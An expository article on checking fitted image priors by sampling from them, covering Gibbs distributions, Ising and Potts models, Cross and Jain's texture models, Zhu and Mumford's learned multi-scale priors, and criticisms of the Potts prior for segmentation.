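# Simulating from a fitted prior to check what it generates

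## What does it mean to simulate from a prior, and what can that reveal?

A prior is a probability distribution over possible images, texts or behaviours before a particular observation is made. A program that removes noise from photographs needs one because many clean pictures could have produced the same noisy picture, and the program has to weigh them against each other. A fitted prior is one whose parameters have been estimated from data, such as a collection of photographs. Researchers usually judge it by how well it fits further data or performs a task such as noise removal. They can also draw random samples from the prior alone, with no observation to guide them, and check whether the samples have the properties its makers intended. This check is a simulation audit, and those properties, stated before anyone draws a sample, are the intended structure.

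The mathematician David Mumford, in *Work in Pattern Theory*, recommends always testing a prior by sampling from it, to see which features of the signal it models accurately and which it does not. In his example, early speech recognition systems relied on features of a speech sound that stay the same from speaker to speaker. These systems could not be used to synthesise speech because they had discarded the raw signal. Later systems had a probability model for each sound and each type of speaker. One can sample artificial speech from such a model to find out how much of real speech it captures. *Pattern Theory*, by Mumford and Desolneux, sets out a general approach to signals that aims to design models whose samples reproduce the look and variability of real signals.

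### Why a score does not show what is typical

Many image priors are Gibbs distributions, a form that comes from the physics of interacting particles. A Gibbs distribution gives an image x the probability

P(x) = exp(−U(x)) / Z.

Here U(x) is the energy of the image, and low energy means high probability. Z is the normalising constant, the sum of exp(−U) over every possible image, which makes the probabilities add up to one. A Markov random field (MRF) is a Gibbs distribution over a grid or network whose energy is a sum of potentials, each depending only on a small group of neighbouring pixels. A typical potential adds a penalty when two adjacent pixels differ.

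*Stochastic Relaxation, Gibbs Distributions, and the Bayesian Restoration of Images* (Geman and Geman, 1984), which made these models popular in image processing, defines an MRF differently. It requires that every image have positive probability and that, given the values of a pixel's neighbours, the rest of the image carry no further information about that pixel. A theorem shows that the two definitions describe the same distributions. This is useful because a modeller can choose potentials freely, whereas conditional probabilities chosen separately for each pixel will seldom fit together into one distribution.

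Distant pixels depend on one another through the chain of local interactions between them, as Pérez (1998) explains in *Markov Random Fields and Images*. A modeller therefore chooses the local terms, and the overall look of the image results from their combination. Pérez adds that no general theory exists for choosing the model, so modellers rely on intuition about which properties are desirable. Someone with good intuitions about pairs of pixels may still misjudge what a million such pairs produce together.

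The formula makes any single image easy to score, but it doesn't show what a typical image looks like. Adding up the potentials over the groups of neighbours gives U(x), and two images are easy to compare because Z cancels in the ratio P(x)/P(y) = exp(U(y) − U(x)). But to know what is typical, one has to know how much of the total probability belongs to, say, images with a few large regions and how much to images with many small ones. That takes a sum over all the images of each sort. A black-and-white image of only 16 by 16 pixels already has 2^256 possible states, as Kato notes in a thesis on MRF models, and one of 64 by 64 has 2^4096. For this reason, Pérez describes Z as generally infeasible to compute. A function that scores paragraphs of text presents the same difficulty, because nobody can apply it to every possible paragraph.

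### A row of pixels

For a single row of black and white pixels, the sum can be calculated by hand. If each pair of equal neighbours multiplies the probability of the row by exp(b), the energy is −b times the number of equal pairs. The row can be generated from left to right, starting with a pixel that is black or white with equal probability. Each later pixel has weight exp(b) for repeating the previous colour and weight 1 for changing, so it repeats with probability exp(b)/(1+exp(b)), whatever the earlier colours were. In a long row, runs of one colour therefore have a mean length of 1+exp(b).

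Physicists call this row the one-dimensional Ising model, a model of a magnet whose atoms point either up or down. Denisov and Hänggi count its configurations in *Domain statistics in a finite Ising chain* and also find that whether each added atom points the opposite way from the one before it is an independent trial. The number of changes along a row of N atoms therefore follows a binomial distribution with mean (N−1)/(1+exp(b)).

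When b = 2.20, neighbours agree 90% of the time and runs average 10 pixels, so a row of 1,000 pixels has about 100 colour changes, give or take nine or ten. The two most probable individual rows are all black and all white, with no changes. Each is exp(220), or roughly 10^95, times as probable as any particular row with 100 changes. But there are about 10^140 rows with exactly 100 changes, so the chance of drawing either uniform row is less than 10^−45.

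The most probable point of a prior differs from a typical sample, and examining one can mislead about the other. Kato remarks that a prior that only favours equal labels at neighbouring pixels would turn the entire image into one region if the labels had no link to the observed grey levels. This correctly describes the most probable labelling, but not necessarily the samples. The first test picture in Geman and Geman is a sample from a model whose only potentials compare neighbouring pixels, on a grid of 128 by 128 pixels with five grey levels. They call the model a "blob process", after the patches it generates, although a picture in one flat grey would have had lower energy. In image restoration, the MAP estimate is the single most probable image given both the prior and the noisy picture. A prior can yield a serviceable MAP estimate even if its samples look nothing like photographs.

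### Drawing the samples

We can sample the row directly by tossing a coin for the first pixel and then a biased coin for each of the others in turn. A grid has no such order, because every interior pixel has neighbours on all sides. The usual method for a grid is Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), a random walk through the possible images designed to visit each one, in the long run, in proportion to its probability.

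The simplest version for images is the single-site Gibbs sampler of Geman and Geman. It starts with any image, even random noise. It goes to one pixel, holds all the others fixed and computes the probability of each value the pixel could take, given its neighbours. It then draws a new value for the pixel from this distribution and moves on to the next pixel. One pass over all the pixels is called a sweep, and the sampler repeats these sweeps many times.

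If the pixel has w white neighbours and k black ones, and the potentials are those of the row, the sampler sets it to white with probability exp(bw)/(exp(bw)+exp(bk)). This probability depends only on the immediate neighbours and can be calculated without Z. In the row with b = 2.20, a pixel between two white ones becomes white with probability 98.8%, so a new black speck appears inside a white run about once in 80 visits. A pixel between a white and a black one is equally likely to become either colour, so the borders between runs can move. Specks appear, grow, shrink and merge until the row has the mixture of run lengths implied by b.

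This works because each redraw uses exactly the conditional probabilities of the Gibbs distribution. If a very large collection of images already follows that distribution and we redraw the same pixel in every one, the collection will still follow it. The sampler is useful because, as Geman and Geman prove, the distribution of its current image approaches the Gibbs distribution from any starting point, provided that it keeps returning to every pixel. Successive images resemble one another, as Pérez cautions, and it is hard to decide when the sampler has run for long enough. Faster samplers and convergence tests exist for these problems.

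A small change to the same procedure produces the most probable image instead. Geman and Geman divide the energy by a number T, the temperature, and lower T slowly over the sweeps. At high T the draws are almost uniform, and at low T they concentrate on the images with the least energy. An audit needs samples from the fitted distribution, so T has to stay at 1 throughout, even if lowering it would give cleaner pictures.

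### The steps of an audit

To audit a prior, one first states the intended structure specifically enough that a measurement could contradict it. One then draws samples, measures them, and compares the measurements with the intended structure or with real data. If there is a mismatch, one traces it to a part of the model, refits that part, and samples again, because changing one potential can alter features that had looked right.

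The measurements are usually marginal statistics, which are distributions of one measured feature collected over many places and samples. The feature might be the difference in brightness between adjacent pixels or the length of a run. Researchers often measure the gap between two such distributions with the KL divergence. If p(v) is the share of real cases in which the feature has the value v, and q(v) is the share among the samples, the divergence is the sum over all v of p(v) log(p(v)/q(v)). It is zero when the two distributions are equal and positive otherwise. Swapping p and q generally changes the result, so researchers have to state the order.

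To apply these steps to the row of pixels, suppose that the modellers want a prior for scanned drawings in which regions average 50 pixels across. They find that neighbouring pixels agree 90% of the time in a stack of scans, so they set b = 2.20. This value seems reasonable, since 90% agreement sounds like a smooth picture and does not seem far from other figures one might have guessed.

The samples are visibly wrong. They change colour about 100 times per 1,000 pixels instead of the intended 20, so their runs average 10 pixels. For runs to average 50 pixels, neighbouring pixels must agree 98% of the time, which requires b = 3.89.

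| | b = 2.20 | b = 3.89 |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbours that agree | 90% | 98% |
| Mean run length | 10 pixels | 50 pixels |
| Colour changes in 1,000 pixels | about 100 | about 20 |

How large the fault appears depends on which feature one measures. If the real rows come from a chain with b = 3.89, the KL divergence between them and the samples is about 0.05 nats for whether two neighbours agree and about 2.6 nats for run lengths. The second value is about fifty times as large because the small error at each pair accumulates over the fifty pixels of an average run. A modeller who looked only at pairs could easily have accepted the model.

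The fault is easy to trace here because the model has a single parameter, b, but scanner noise could be the reason its value is wrong. If the scanner flips a little over 4% of the pixels at random, agreement between neighbours falls from 98% to 90%, even though the drawings have regions of the intended size. The makers would then have fitted b correctly to the noisy scans, not to the drawings, and checking neighbour agreement on further scans from the same machine would have found no error. Simulating from the prior reveals the mismatch because the makers had stated, independently of the scans, what the regions should look like.

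After the refit to b = 3.89, the mean run length is right, but a second round of samples shows that run lengths vary widely. They follow a geometric distribution, in which each additional pixel makes a run less probable by a constant factor, so the most common run is a single pixel whatever the value of b. *Statistically interacting quasiparticles in Ising chains* (2007) derives this distribution by a different method from that of Denisov and Hänggi. At b = 3.89, about one run in six is shorter than 10 pixels, and more than one in eight is longer than 100. This prior is adequate if the makers only wanted regions that average 50 pixels. No value of b will produce regions of roughly equal size, which would require a potential that takes in more than two pixels at a time.

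Real image priors make the tracing much harder. In *A Generative Perspective on MRFs in Low-Level Vision*, Schmidt, Gao and Roth carried out the whole sequence on several widely used ones, reviving a method that Zhu and Mumford used in the 1990s. They drew thousands of samples, used KL divergence to compare histograms of pixel differences and other local features with those of natural photographs, and looked for the cause of the mismatches in the shape of the potentials. Then they learned more flexible potentials and sampled again. They point out that a potential in an MRF does not correspond directly to the marginal statistic of the feature it acts on. In a row of pixels, b and the rate of agreement determine each other. On a grid, two adjacent pixels also influence each other through the pixels around them, so the same b produces more agreement than it would in a row. A modeller who copies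 the histogram of real images into the potential will therefore generally not get that histogram back in the samples.

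## What did the first samples from learned natural-image priors show?

George Cross and Anil Jain were among the first researchers to fit Markov random fields to photographs and then draw samples from the fitted models. They published the work in 1983, and Cross (1980), in *Markov Random Field Texture Models*, gives a longer account. They modelled texture, the fine pattern of a surface such as grass, sand or brick. Cross notes that earlier researchers had accepted a texture model if its parameters helped a program to classify images, or if it fitted better than a few rivals. He set a harder standard, that people should be unable to tell a generated texture from a real one. Lewis and Woodfill, in *Comments on Cross and Jain, Markov Random Field Texture Models*, point out that Julian Besag, the statistician whose mathematics Cross and Jain used, had fitted similar models to data from wheat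 plots but had not compared real and simulated data by eye.

### Fitting and generating textures

Cross took twelve pictures from an album of texture photographs and cut each into pieces of 64 by 64 pixels. He made one version in black and white and another in eight grey levels. In his model, each pixel's value follows a binomial distribution whose parameter depends on a weighted sum of the neighbouring pixels. Positive weights make neighbours alike, so clusters form, and negative weights on more distant pixels keep the clusters small. He estimated the weights by maximum likelihood, which here means choosing the values that make the observed pixels most probable given their neighbours.

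He then checked the models with a chi-square test and by generating new images. For the test, he took each arrangement of neighbours that occurs in a picture, counted how often the middle pixel took each value, and compared the counts with the model's predictions. To generate images, his sampler picks two pixels with different grey levels and exchanges them if the new image would be more probable. If it would be less probable, the sampler exchanges them with a probability equal to the ratio of the new image's probability to the old one's. Exchanges don't change the number of pixels at each grey level. The sampler usually settled within about ten passes over the image.

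The synthetic grass, sand, cork and paper resembled the originals. The synthetic brick wall had clusters of roughly the right size and a vertical grain, but no rectangles. The synthetic fur and wood had a fine, even pattern, although the originals vary across the image. The model applies the same rule at every pixel, so its patterns tend to be uniform across the image.

For some of the black-and-white textures, the chi-square test and the generated images pointed in opposite directions.

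| Texture | Pieces that passed the best chi-square test | Generated image |
|---|---|---|
| Grass | 16 of 16 | Resembled the original |
| Brick wall | 16 of 16 | Lacked the regular rectangles |
| Straw screening | 5 of 16 | Closely resembled the original |

The brick wall pattern repeats about every 20 pixels, but the test covers only a pixel and its immediate neighbours. In the straw picture, a few arrangements of neighbouring pixels make up nearly the whole image, and the model predicted the rare ones badly. These rare arrangements evidently contribute little to how straw looks. The comparison is a little unfair to the test, because Cross generated most of the images from a model with a wider neighbourhood, and pieces of 64 by 64 pixels were too small to test that model reliably. He also judged resemblance himself, from one generated image per texture, using a short list of attributes such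 as direction and cluster size. Even so, the generated picture of the brick wall plainly has no bricks in it.

### What the hand-chosen priors assumed

A texture model covers one kind of surface. A prior for restoring photographs has to cover arbitrary views of the world, and by the 1990s researchers had proposed many of them. Most had an energy of the form

U(I) = Σ [ψ(horizontal difference) + ψ(vertical difference)],

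where the sum runs over the pixels of the image I, the differences are those between adjacent pixels, and ψ is the potential. A quadratic ψ makes large differences very expensive and so discourages sharp edges. Other versions of ψ rise at first and then level off, so that the jump in brightness at the border of an object costs little more than a moderate difference would.

Zhu and Mumford (1997), in *Prior Learning and Gibbs Reaction-Diffusion*, object that these priors had little empirical or theoretical support. Researchers had adapted them from physical models or chosen them for mathematical convenience. Nobody had shown that differences between adjacent pixels were the right feature, or which ψ was best. People also photograph scenes from any distance, so a good prior should describe a shrunken picture as well as it describes the original. None of the existing priors did this on a two-dimensional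 grid.

To find out what photographs have in common, Zhu and Mumford collected 44 pictures of indoor, outdoor, urban and rural scenes and rescaled their intensities to run from 0 to 31. The histogram of intensities varied widely from picture to picture, but the histogram of differences between horizontally adjacent pixels was nearly the same in all of them. This second histogram had a sharp peak and many more extreme values than a Gaussian with the same mean and variance, as one would expect of pictures with fairly flat regions and abrupt borders between them.

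This histogram also hardly changed when they shrank the pictures once or twice by averaging blocks of 2 by 2 pixels. In random noise, the histogram changes with each step, because averaging four independent values divides the variance by four. Zhu and Mumford attribute the stability in photographs to scenes containing objects of all sizes and people viewing them from arbitrary distances. They now had measured properties that a prior ought to reproduce, whatever potentials it used.

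### From histograms to potentials

They took the method for building such a prior from work on textures. Zhu, Wu and Mumford (1997), in *Minimax Entropy Principle and Its Application to Texture Modeling*, begin with a set of filters. A filter computes one number at each pixel from the intensities around it, such as the difference between the pixel and its right-hand neighbour. Let H_F(z; I) be the share of pixels in image I at which filter F gives the value z, and let μ_F(z) be the average of that share over the training images. The prior p has to reproduce these averages, so for every filter F and every value z,

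Σ p(I) H_F(z; I) = μ_F(z),

where the sum runs over all possible images.

Many distributions satisfy these conditions. One gives equal probability to each training image and none to any other. Its samples would look perfect because they would be the training photographs, but it would be useless for new images. Zhu and colleagues instead choose the distribution with the greatest entropy, −Σ p(I) log p(I), which is the most random one the conditions allow.

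To find it, one attaches a multiplier λ_F(z) to each condition and sets the derivative with respect to each p(I) to zero. If n is the number of pixels, this gives

log p(I) = constant − Σ_F Σ_z λ_F(z) n H_F(z; I).

The product n H_F(z; I) is the number of pixels at which the filter gives the value z. Adding up λ_F(z) times that number over all values of z is the same as going through the image and adding λ_F of the filter's value at each pixel v. Therefore

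p(I) = (1/Z) exp(−Σ_F Σ_v λ_F(F's value at v)).

This is a Gibbs distribution with one potential for each filter. The modeller chooses the filters, but the shape of each λ_F comes from the data. If the condition fixes an average reward instead of histograms, the same steps give a distribution proportional to exp(reward / temperature).

The row of black and white pixels with b = 2.20 is a small example. It has the greatest entropy of all rows in which neighbours agree 90% of the time. That condition sets only how often neighbours agree, so the short runs are those of the most random row that meets it.

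On a grid with several filters, no formula gives the potentials, so Zhu and colleagues find them by repeated sampling:

1. Set every potential to zero, so that the samples are pure noise.
2. Draw images from the current model with the Gibbs sampler.
3. Compute the histogram of each filter's values in these images and compare it with the histogram from the photographs.
4. If a value occurs too often in the samples, raise the potential at that value, and if it occurs too rarely, lower the potential. Then return to step 2.

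In the row, neighbours agree 50% of the time at b = 0, 73% at b = 1 and 88% at b = 2, so the procedure keeps raising b until it reaches 2.20. Zhu and colleagues show that the solution is unique under mild conditions, and that it is the maximum-likelihood fit among Gibbs distributions with these filters. So fitting the model already involves simulating from it, although only the histograms of the chosen filters affect the result.

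### Choosing the filters

Someone still has to decide which filters to include. Let f be the true distribution of images. Since p reproduces the averages on which log p depends, log p has the same average under f as under p. The KL divergence from f to p therefore simplifies to

KL(f, p) = entropy(p) − entropy(f).

The entropy of f is fixed, so the best set of filters is the one whose maximum-entropy distribution has the lowest entropy. Zhu and colleagues call this the minimax entropy principle and the resulting texture model FRAME (*Filters, Random Fields and Maximum Entropy (FRAME)*, 1998). A filter of 33 by 33 pixels needs no more parameters than one of 3 by 3, so FRAME can describe larger structures than models like Cross's, in which the number of parameters grows too fast to handle more than small groups of pixels.

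Trying every set of filters would take too long, so they add one at a time. After each addition they refit the model, draw new samples, and look for the filter whose histogram in the samples differs most from its histogram in the real image, after allowing for chance variation. In an example with animal fur, they started from noise and first added a filter that compares a pixel with its surroundings, which reduced entropy by an estimated 4,492 or so. The estimated reductions from the next four filters were about 1,146, 640, 318 and 135.

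The filter with an estimated value of 1,146 responds to stripes at an angle of 120 degrees. In the first round, when the samples were still noise, its estimated value was only 19. Fitting the first filter turned this small mismatch into the largest one remaining. Ranking all the filters just once, at the start, would have placed this one near the bottom.

For natural photographs, Zhu and Mumford used a simpler score. They measured the distance between two histograms as half the sum of their absolute differences, which is 0 for identical histograms and 1 for histograms with no overlap. A filter's score is the average distance from each photograph's histogram to that of the model's samples, minus the average distance from each photograph's histogram to the average histogram of the photographs. The subtraction lowers the scores of features that vary from photograph to photograph. Raw intensity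 therefore scores low, even though any single photograph's intensity histogram is far from that of the samples.

### Speckles instead of regions

The highest-scoring filter, at 0.642, compares a pixel with the average of its four neighbours. After Zhu and Mumford fitted a model with this filter alone, its score fell almost to zero. They then added horizontal and vertical differences. In the journal article, they explain that earlier priors used these two filters and that they left larger filters with higher scores for a second experiment. *Learning Generic Prior Models for Visual Computation*, a shorter account of the work, instead presents all three filters as the winners under the score. If the journal article is right, the scores had already suggested that larger structures were missing.

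The learned potentials seemed to vindicate the better hand-chosen ones. All three were low near zero and levelled off for large values. On the curve fitted to the horizontal differences, the energy of a jump of 22 grey levels is only about 0.09 higher than that of a jump of 11. Researchers had recommended this shape for preserving edges, and fitting to data had now produced it without anyone imposing it.

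Zhu and Mumford then drew a sample of 256 by 256 pixels. In their words, the potentials "only generate small speckles instead of big regions and long edges". They also sampled from the older hand-chosen priors and found even fewer features.

The speckles revealed a mistake in the usual argument for potentials that level off. Such potentials preserve edges already in the picture, which is enough when a program restores a noisy photograph, because the photograph supplies the edges. A sample is generated without a photograph, so any long edge has to come from the prior, and nothing in the three potentials lines up jumps in brightness over a long distance.

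The fault was visible in the size of regions and the length of edges, neither of which had been used to fit the model. The three fitted histograms would not have revealed it, because the learning procedure had adjusted the potentials until those histograms matched the ones from photographs. In principle, another filter's histogram could have revealed it. Zhu and Mumford rely on a theorem that the histograms of all possible linear filters together determine the distribution of images, so a wrong model must get at least one of them wrong. The theorem doesn't identify which one, and a modeller can compute only a few. Zhu and Mumford used the speckled sample to score the other filters in their collection, and concluded that the model needed filters at larger scales.

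### Potentials that turned upside down

For the second experiment they repeatedly averaged each image in 2 by 2 blocks, giving four levels, from the full image down to one in which each pixel is the mean of an 8 by 8 block. They required horizontal and vertical differences to have the same histogram at all four levels, as is nearly true in photographs. The resulting model has eight potentials, one for each direction at each level.

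Early in the learning, all the potentials had the familiar shape, with low energy for small differences and high energy for large ones. Then the potential for horizontal differences at the coarsest level inverted, giving large differences lower energy than small ones. The potentials at the next two levels inverted one after the other, and only the potential for the full image kept its original shape. The potentials for vertical differences behaved similarly. Zhu and Mumford write that no earlier prior in computer vision had such inverted potentials, although they had seen similar ones in their texture models. Cross's negative weights on distant pixels had a related effect, favouring contrast over a distance.

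The curves fitted to the horizontal potentials show how strong the reversal was. The table gives the energy of a difference of 20 grey levels relative to no difference.

| Size of the block averaged into one pixel | Energy of a difference of 20 |
|---|---|
| 1 by 1 (full image) | +3.1 |
| 2 by 2 | −1.5 |
| 4 by 4 | −3.1 |
| 8 by 8 | −3.8 |

Other things being equal, an image with a difference of 20 between adjacent 8 by 8 blocks is about 46 times as probable as one with no difference. Potentials of this kind could favour ever larger contrasts if intensities had no limit, but here no difference can exceed 31, so the model remains a valid distribution.

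The reversal may come from the learning procedure. The potential on the full image penalises small differences, so pixels over a wide area become alike, and the samples probably have too few strong contrasts between large blocks. The procedure then lowers the potential for strong contrasts at the coarse levels, and keeps lowering it even after the penalty has become a bonus. Zhu and Mumford explain that the result is useful because averaging over blocks removes most noise. A large difference between two single pixels is often noise, but a large difference between two blocks is more likely to be the border of an object.

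They also showed the effect in isolation, using two potentials set by hand. One smoothed the image at the finest level, and the other was an inverted potential at the next level. They started from noise and changed the image step by step to lower its energy. An inverted filter that treats all directions alike produced blobs like a leopard's spots, and filters tuned to particular directions could produce stripes like a zebra's.

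A 384 by 384 pixel sample from the learned four-level model had regions of several sizes and stronger contrasts at their borders, neither of which had appeared in the speckled picture. Its histograms at the four levels were almost indistinguishable, but Zhu and Mumford had fitted the model to make them so. The regions are better evidence of improvement because no potential refers to a region. They are not fully independent evidence, though, because the model uses the contrast between large blocks, which comes much closer to describing regions than the contrast between two pixels does.

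### Checking the sampler

The potentials changed throughout the learning, which took more than 10,000 sweeps of the Gibbs sampler. The regions in the final image might therefore have been left over from earlier versions of the model because the sampler had not had time to remove them. To rule this out, Zhu and Mumford fixed the learned potentials and restarted the sampler from a noise image. After 6,000 sweeps, it produced a similar-looking image.

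The restart shows that the final potentials can produce the regions without help from the earlier stages. It is weaker evidence that the sampler had converged, because they ran it only once and compared the result with the original by eye. The sampler also moves slowly in a model like this. Changing one pixel by the full range of 31 grey levels changes the mean of an 8 by 8 block by less than half a level, so a large region can form or disappear only through many small steps. In *Exploring Texture Ensembles by Efficient Markov Chain Monte Carlo*, Zhu, Liu and Wu later acknowledged that updating one pixel at a time can be very inefficient when filters are large, and proposed moves that alter whole patches.

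### How much the pictures established

Zhu and Mumford also added noise to a photograph of a lobster boat and restored it with the four-level model and with two hand-chosen priors whose potentials level off. The four-level model appeared to recover the boat best, especially its top, but it exaggerated the texture of the water. The inverted potentials that strengthen real borders can also strengthen accidental contrasts. The comparison used a single photograph, and they reported no error figures for it.

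A few samples are enough to count against the three-filter model, because a 256 by 256 pixel image has plenty of room for large regions and a typical sample had none. One printed sample and one restart are weaker evidence for the four-level model, because images that look similar can differ in statistics that the eye misses. Zhu and Mumford scored the filters again on the new sample, but they judged its regions and borders by eye, whereas Schmidt and colleagues later used measurements.

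Zhu and Mumford called the new samples "still far from realistic" and thought that such priors could do little beyond image restoration. They blamed the assumption that every feature is equally likely at every position in the image, and proposed that better priors should include the geometry of objects. Cross had similarly suggested, for his brick wall, that a program given the size and orientation of the bricks could draw their outlines first and use a Markov random field only to fill them in.

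## How can a rule that fits locally generate the wrong overall structure?

Zhu and Mumford's three-filter model matched the differences between adjacent pixels but still generated speckles. A much simpler prior, which physicists understand in detail, can fail in the same way. Programs use it to divide a picture into regions, for example by labelling each pixel of a satellite photograph as field, road or water. The prior gives higher probability to images in which neighbouring pixels share a label.

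Hurn, Husby and Rue, in *A Tutorial on Image Analysis*, build this prior from the single-pixel rule already used for the row: each colour has a probability proportional to exp(bk), where k is now the number of the pixel's four neighbours with that colour. The distribution over whole images that gives every pixel this rule is

P(x) = exp(b × number of equal neighbouring pairs) / Z.

With two labels, this is the Ising model, now on a grid instead of a row. With more than two, it is the Potts model. The number b is called the coupling.

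### One label takes over

In the row of pixels with b = 2.20, the first pixel has almost no influence on distant ones: the pixel twenty places along has the same colour with probability 50.6%, barely better than chance. Hurn and colleagues consider a growing grid whose edge pixels have fixed colours, and how the edge affects the pixel at the centre. The edge's influence dies out when b is below ln(1+√2), about 0.88, but above that value it persists however large the grid becomes. Physicists call this abrupt change a phase transition. For q labels it occurs at b = ln(1+√q), which is 1.01 for three labels and 1.10 for four.

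A counting argument that goes back to the physicist Rudolf Peierls explains why a grid differs from a row. In a row, a change of colour multiplies the probability by exp(−b), however long the run that follows. On a grid, every unit of a region's border contributes that factor, so the border of a 50 by 50 pixel patch multiplies the probability by exp(−200b). But a long border can take many shapes. It can continue in at most three directions at each step, so there are at most about 3^L borders of length L through a given point, and their combined weight is at most about (3 exp(−b))^L. If b is above ln 3, or 1.10, this weight shrinks quickly as L grows, so long borders are rare and patches of the less common colour stay small. The true threshold for two labels is lower because the bound includes borders that cross themselves. Below the true threshold, the number of possible shapes outweighs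 the low probability of each one, and borders run all over the image.

Physicists have solved the two-label model exactly, and their formulas give these values for a large grid:

| Coupling b | Neighbours that agree | Pixels with the commoner label |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 64% | 50% |
| 0.80 | 78% | 50% |
| 0.88 (transition) | 85% | 50% |
| 0.93 | 90% | 92% |
| 1.00 | 94% | 96% |
| 2.20 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

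In the row example, neighbouring pixels in the scanned drawings agreed 90% of the time. On a grid, fitting b to that figure gives about 0.93. Even if the drawings are half black and half white, the samples will be about 92% one colour, with black dominant in some and white in others. A low enough b would restore the balance between the colours, but neighbours would then agree at most 85% of the time. So no value of b works well for a drawing made of broad black and white regions of equal total area. This problem is not apparent from the rule for a single pixel. At b = 0.93, a pixel with three black neighbours and one white one is black with probability 87%, which seems like a reasonable amount of smoothing.

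### The case against the Potts prior

In 1996 Morris, Descombes and Zerubia published a conference paper titled *The Ising/Potts model is not well suited to segmentation tasks*. Descombes, Morris and Zerubia repeated the criticism in a 1997 French journal article, *Quelques améliorations à la segmentation d'images bayésienne*, and supported it with simulations. They sampled a Potts model with four labels at several couplings. Below the transition, the samples were very noisy. Above it, one label soon dominated, leaving a uniform background with some scattered noise.

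They also divided a noisy aerial photograph into regions by hand to find what coupling a good segmentation implies, and fitted the Potts model to the result by maximum likelihood. The fitted coupling was 1.09 in the units used here, within a tenth of the transition for either three or four labels. A sample at that coupling looked nothing like an image made of uniform regions. Maximum likelihood makes the expected number of equal pairs match the number in the hand-made segmentation, so the sample was wrong even though the model had the right average for its only feature.

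Segmenting the photograph automatically with the fitted coupling left noise in the result. A coupling of 2.4 removed the noise but also many details. Practitioners therefore need a coupling more than twice the fitted value, and at that strength a sample from the prior is almost entirely one label.

Descombes and colleagues trace the problem to the feature itself, the number of unequal pairs, which does not distinguish noise from borders. An isolated wrong pixel has four unequal pairs, so the model penalises 25 such specks exactly as much as one straight border across an image 100 pixels wide. A modeller who raises b to suppress the specks also suppresses the border. They add that images with interesting regions all correspond to nearly the same coupling, close to the transition. In practice the parameter can only sort images into noise, nearly uniform images and "the rest of the world".

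### Does the large-scale behaviour matter once there are data?

In *On the Statistical Analysis of Dirty Pictures*, Besag (1986) assumes only that the random field represents the local characteristics of the true scene. He acknowledges that a reconstruction may reflect undesirable large-scale properties of the field, and proposes a method that does not depend on them. The method goes from pixel to pixel, assigning each the most probable label given its own record and its neighbours' current labels, until the labels stop changing. It usually starts from the labels suggested by the records alone and stops at a nearby solution, so it is unlikely to end at an image with a single label. Besag tested it on scenes that did not come from the assumed field.

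The formulas in Hurn and colleagues make it possible to work out when the data are strong enough for this to be safe. Suppose that there are two labels and the camera records the wrong one at a fraction p of the pixels. Agreeing with the record at a pixel then adds ln((1−p)/p) to the log-probability of an image, and each equal pair adds b. Now consider a true black square of s by s pixels on a white background. Relabelling it white removes 4s unequal pairs and gains 4sb. The relabelled image fits the records worse, by (1−2p) ln((1−p)/p) per pixel on average, because some of the records are themselves wrong. The original is therefore the more probable of the two only if

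s > 4b / ((1−2p) ln((1−p)/p)).

| Wrong records | Smallest square that survives, b = 0.88 | Smallest square that survives, b = 2.40 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | about 2 pixels across | about 5 |
| 25% | about 6 | about 17 |
| 40% | about 43 | about 118 |

Besag's position holds up well for large regions under moderate noise, because the evidence for a region grows with its area and the penalty grows only with its border. It fails for thin structures. A straight path one pixel wide has two unequal pairs for every pixel of its length, so lengthening it increases the penalty as fast as the evidence. At b = 0.88 the path survives if the camera misrecords fewer than about 10% of pixels, and at b = 2.40 only if it misrecords fewer than about 0.8%. This agrees with the experience of Descombes and colleagues, who found that the Potts prior gives acceptable results when the data contain little noise, though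 a random field may then be more sophisticated than the task needs. With noisier data, practitioners raise the coupling and lose the fine structures.

Where data are missing altogether, the reconstruction depends on the prior and the data around the gap, so the prior's large-scale behaviour shows directly in the result. People disagree more broadly about whether to judge a prior apart from any data, but such gaps are common enough that anyone who designs priors can't ignore them.

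### Priors that distinguish borders from noise

Descombes and colleagues replaced the Potts prior with the "chien" model (French for "dog"), whose potentials act on blocks of 3 by 3 pixels. With two labels there are 512 possible blocks, which fall into 51 classes if blocks that differ only by rotation or by swapping black and white are treated as the same. Fifty free parameters would be too many to set sensibly, so they tied them to three quantities, an energy e per unit length of edge, an energy l per unit length of line, and an energy n for noise.

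A 3 by 3 window sliding sideways across a straight vertical edge straddles it in two positions, once with one column on the left side and once with two. The blocks in these two positions belong to the same class, so that class must have energy e/2 for the edge to have energy e per unit length. Similar equations give diagonal edges the same energy per unit length as vertical ones, and give lines one pixel wide their own energy. A uniform block has zero energy. Any other block that does not belong to an edge or a line counts as noise and has energy n. A modeller can therefore give specks a high energy while keeping the energy of edges and lines low, which no coupling in the Potts model can do.

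Samples from the chien model still differed from real segmented images. However, the length of edges and the number of lines in the samples varied with the parameters, so a modeller could adapt them to the structures in a picture. Descombes and colleagues then compared the two priors on two synthetic images with known labels and added noise. On the first, which had smooth outlines and no fine structures, the Potts prior led to 99 wrongly labelled pixels and the chien model to 85. On the second, which had a very ragged outline, the counts were 342 and 299. These reductions of 13 to 14% come from only one noisy version of each image. In a satellite image of Dutch farmland, the chien model better preserved the paths between fields. But it needs more computation than the Potts model, and the approximate fitting methods that work tolerably for the Potts model proved ineffective for the chien model.

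Tjelmeland and Besag (1998), in *Markov Random Fields with Higher‐order Interactions*, also modelled groups of pixels larger than neighbouring pairs, using a hexagonal grid. Besag had earlier designed his method to avoid the large-scale properties of the prior. Van Lieshout, in *Probabilistic image modelling*, places their model among several that give some control over the overall appearance of images while keeping the rule for each pixel local. She also describes priors with separate terms for the area and perimeter of each connected region, and priors that penalise narrow necks, small islands and sharp capes. These models take more effort to specify and fit, so Arnesen and Tjelmeland (2015), in *Fully Bayesian binary Markov random field models*, also put a prior on the field's parameters and devised an MCMC sampler to estimate them from data.

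Researchers still examine new priors by sampling from them. *Random spanning tree Markov random field priors for Bayesian inverse problems* (Everink, 2026) starts from a familiar prior that penalises brightness differences between neighbouring pixels, but applies the penalty only along a random spanning tree, which links all the pixels without forming loops. A grid of n pixels has nearly 2n neighbouring pairs but a tree has only n−1 links, so about half the pairs are not penalised. Two adjacent pixels may be connected only by a long path through the tree, and they can then differ sharply with little penalty.

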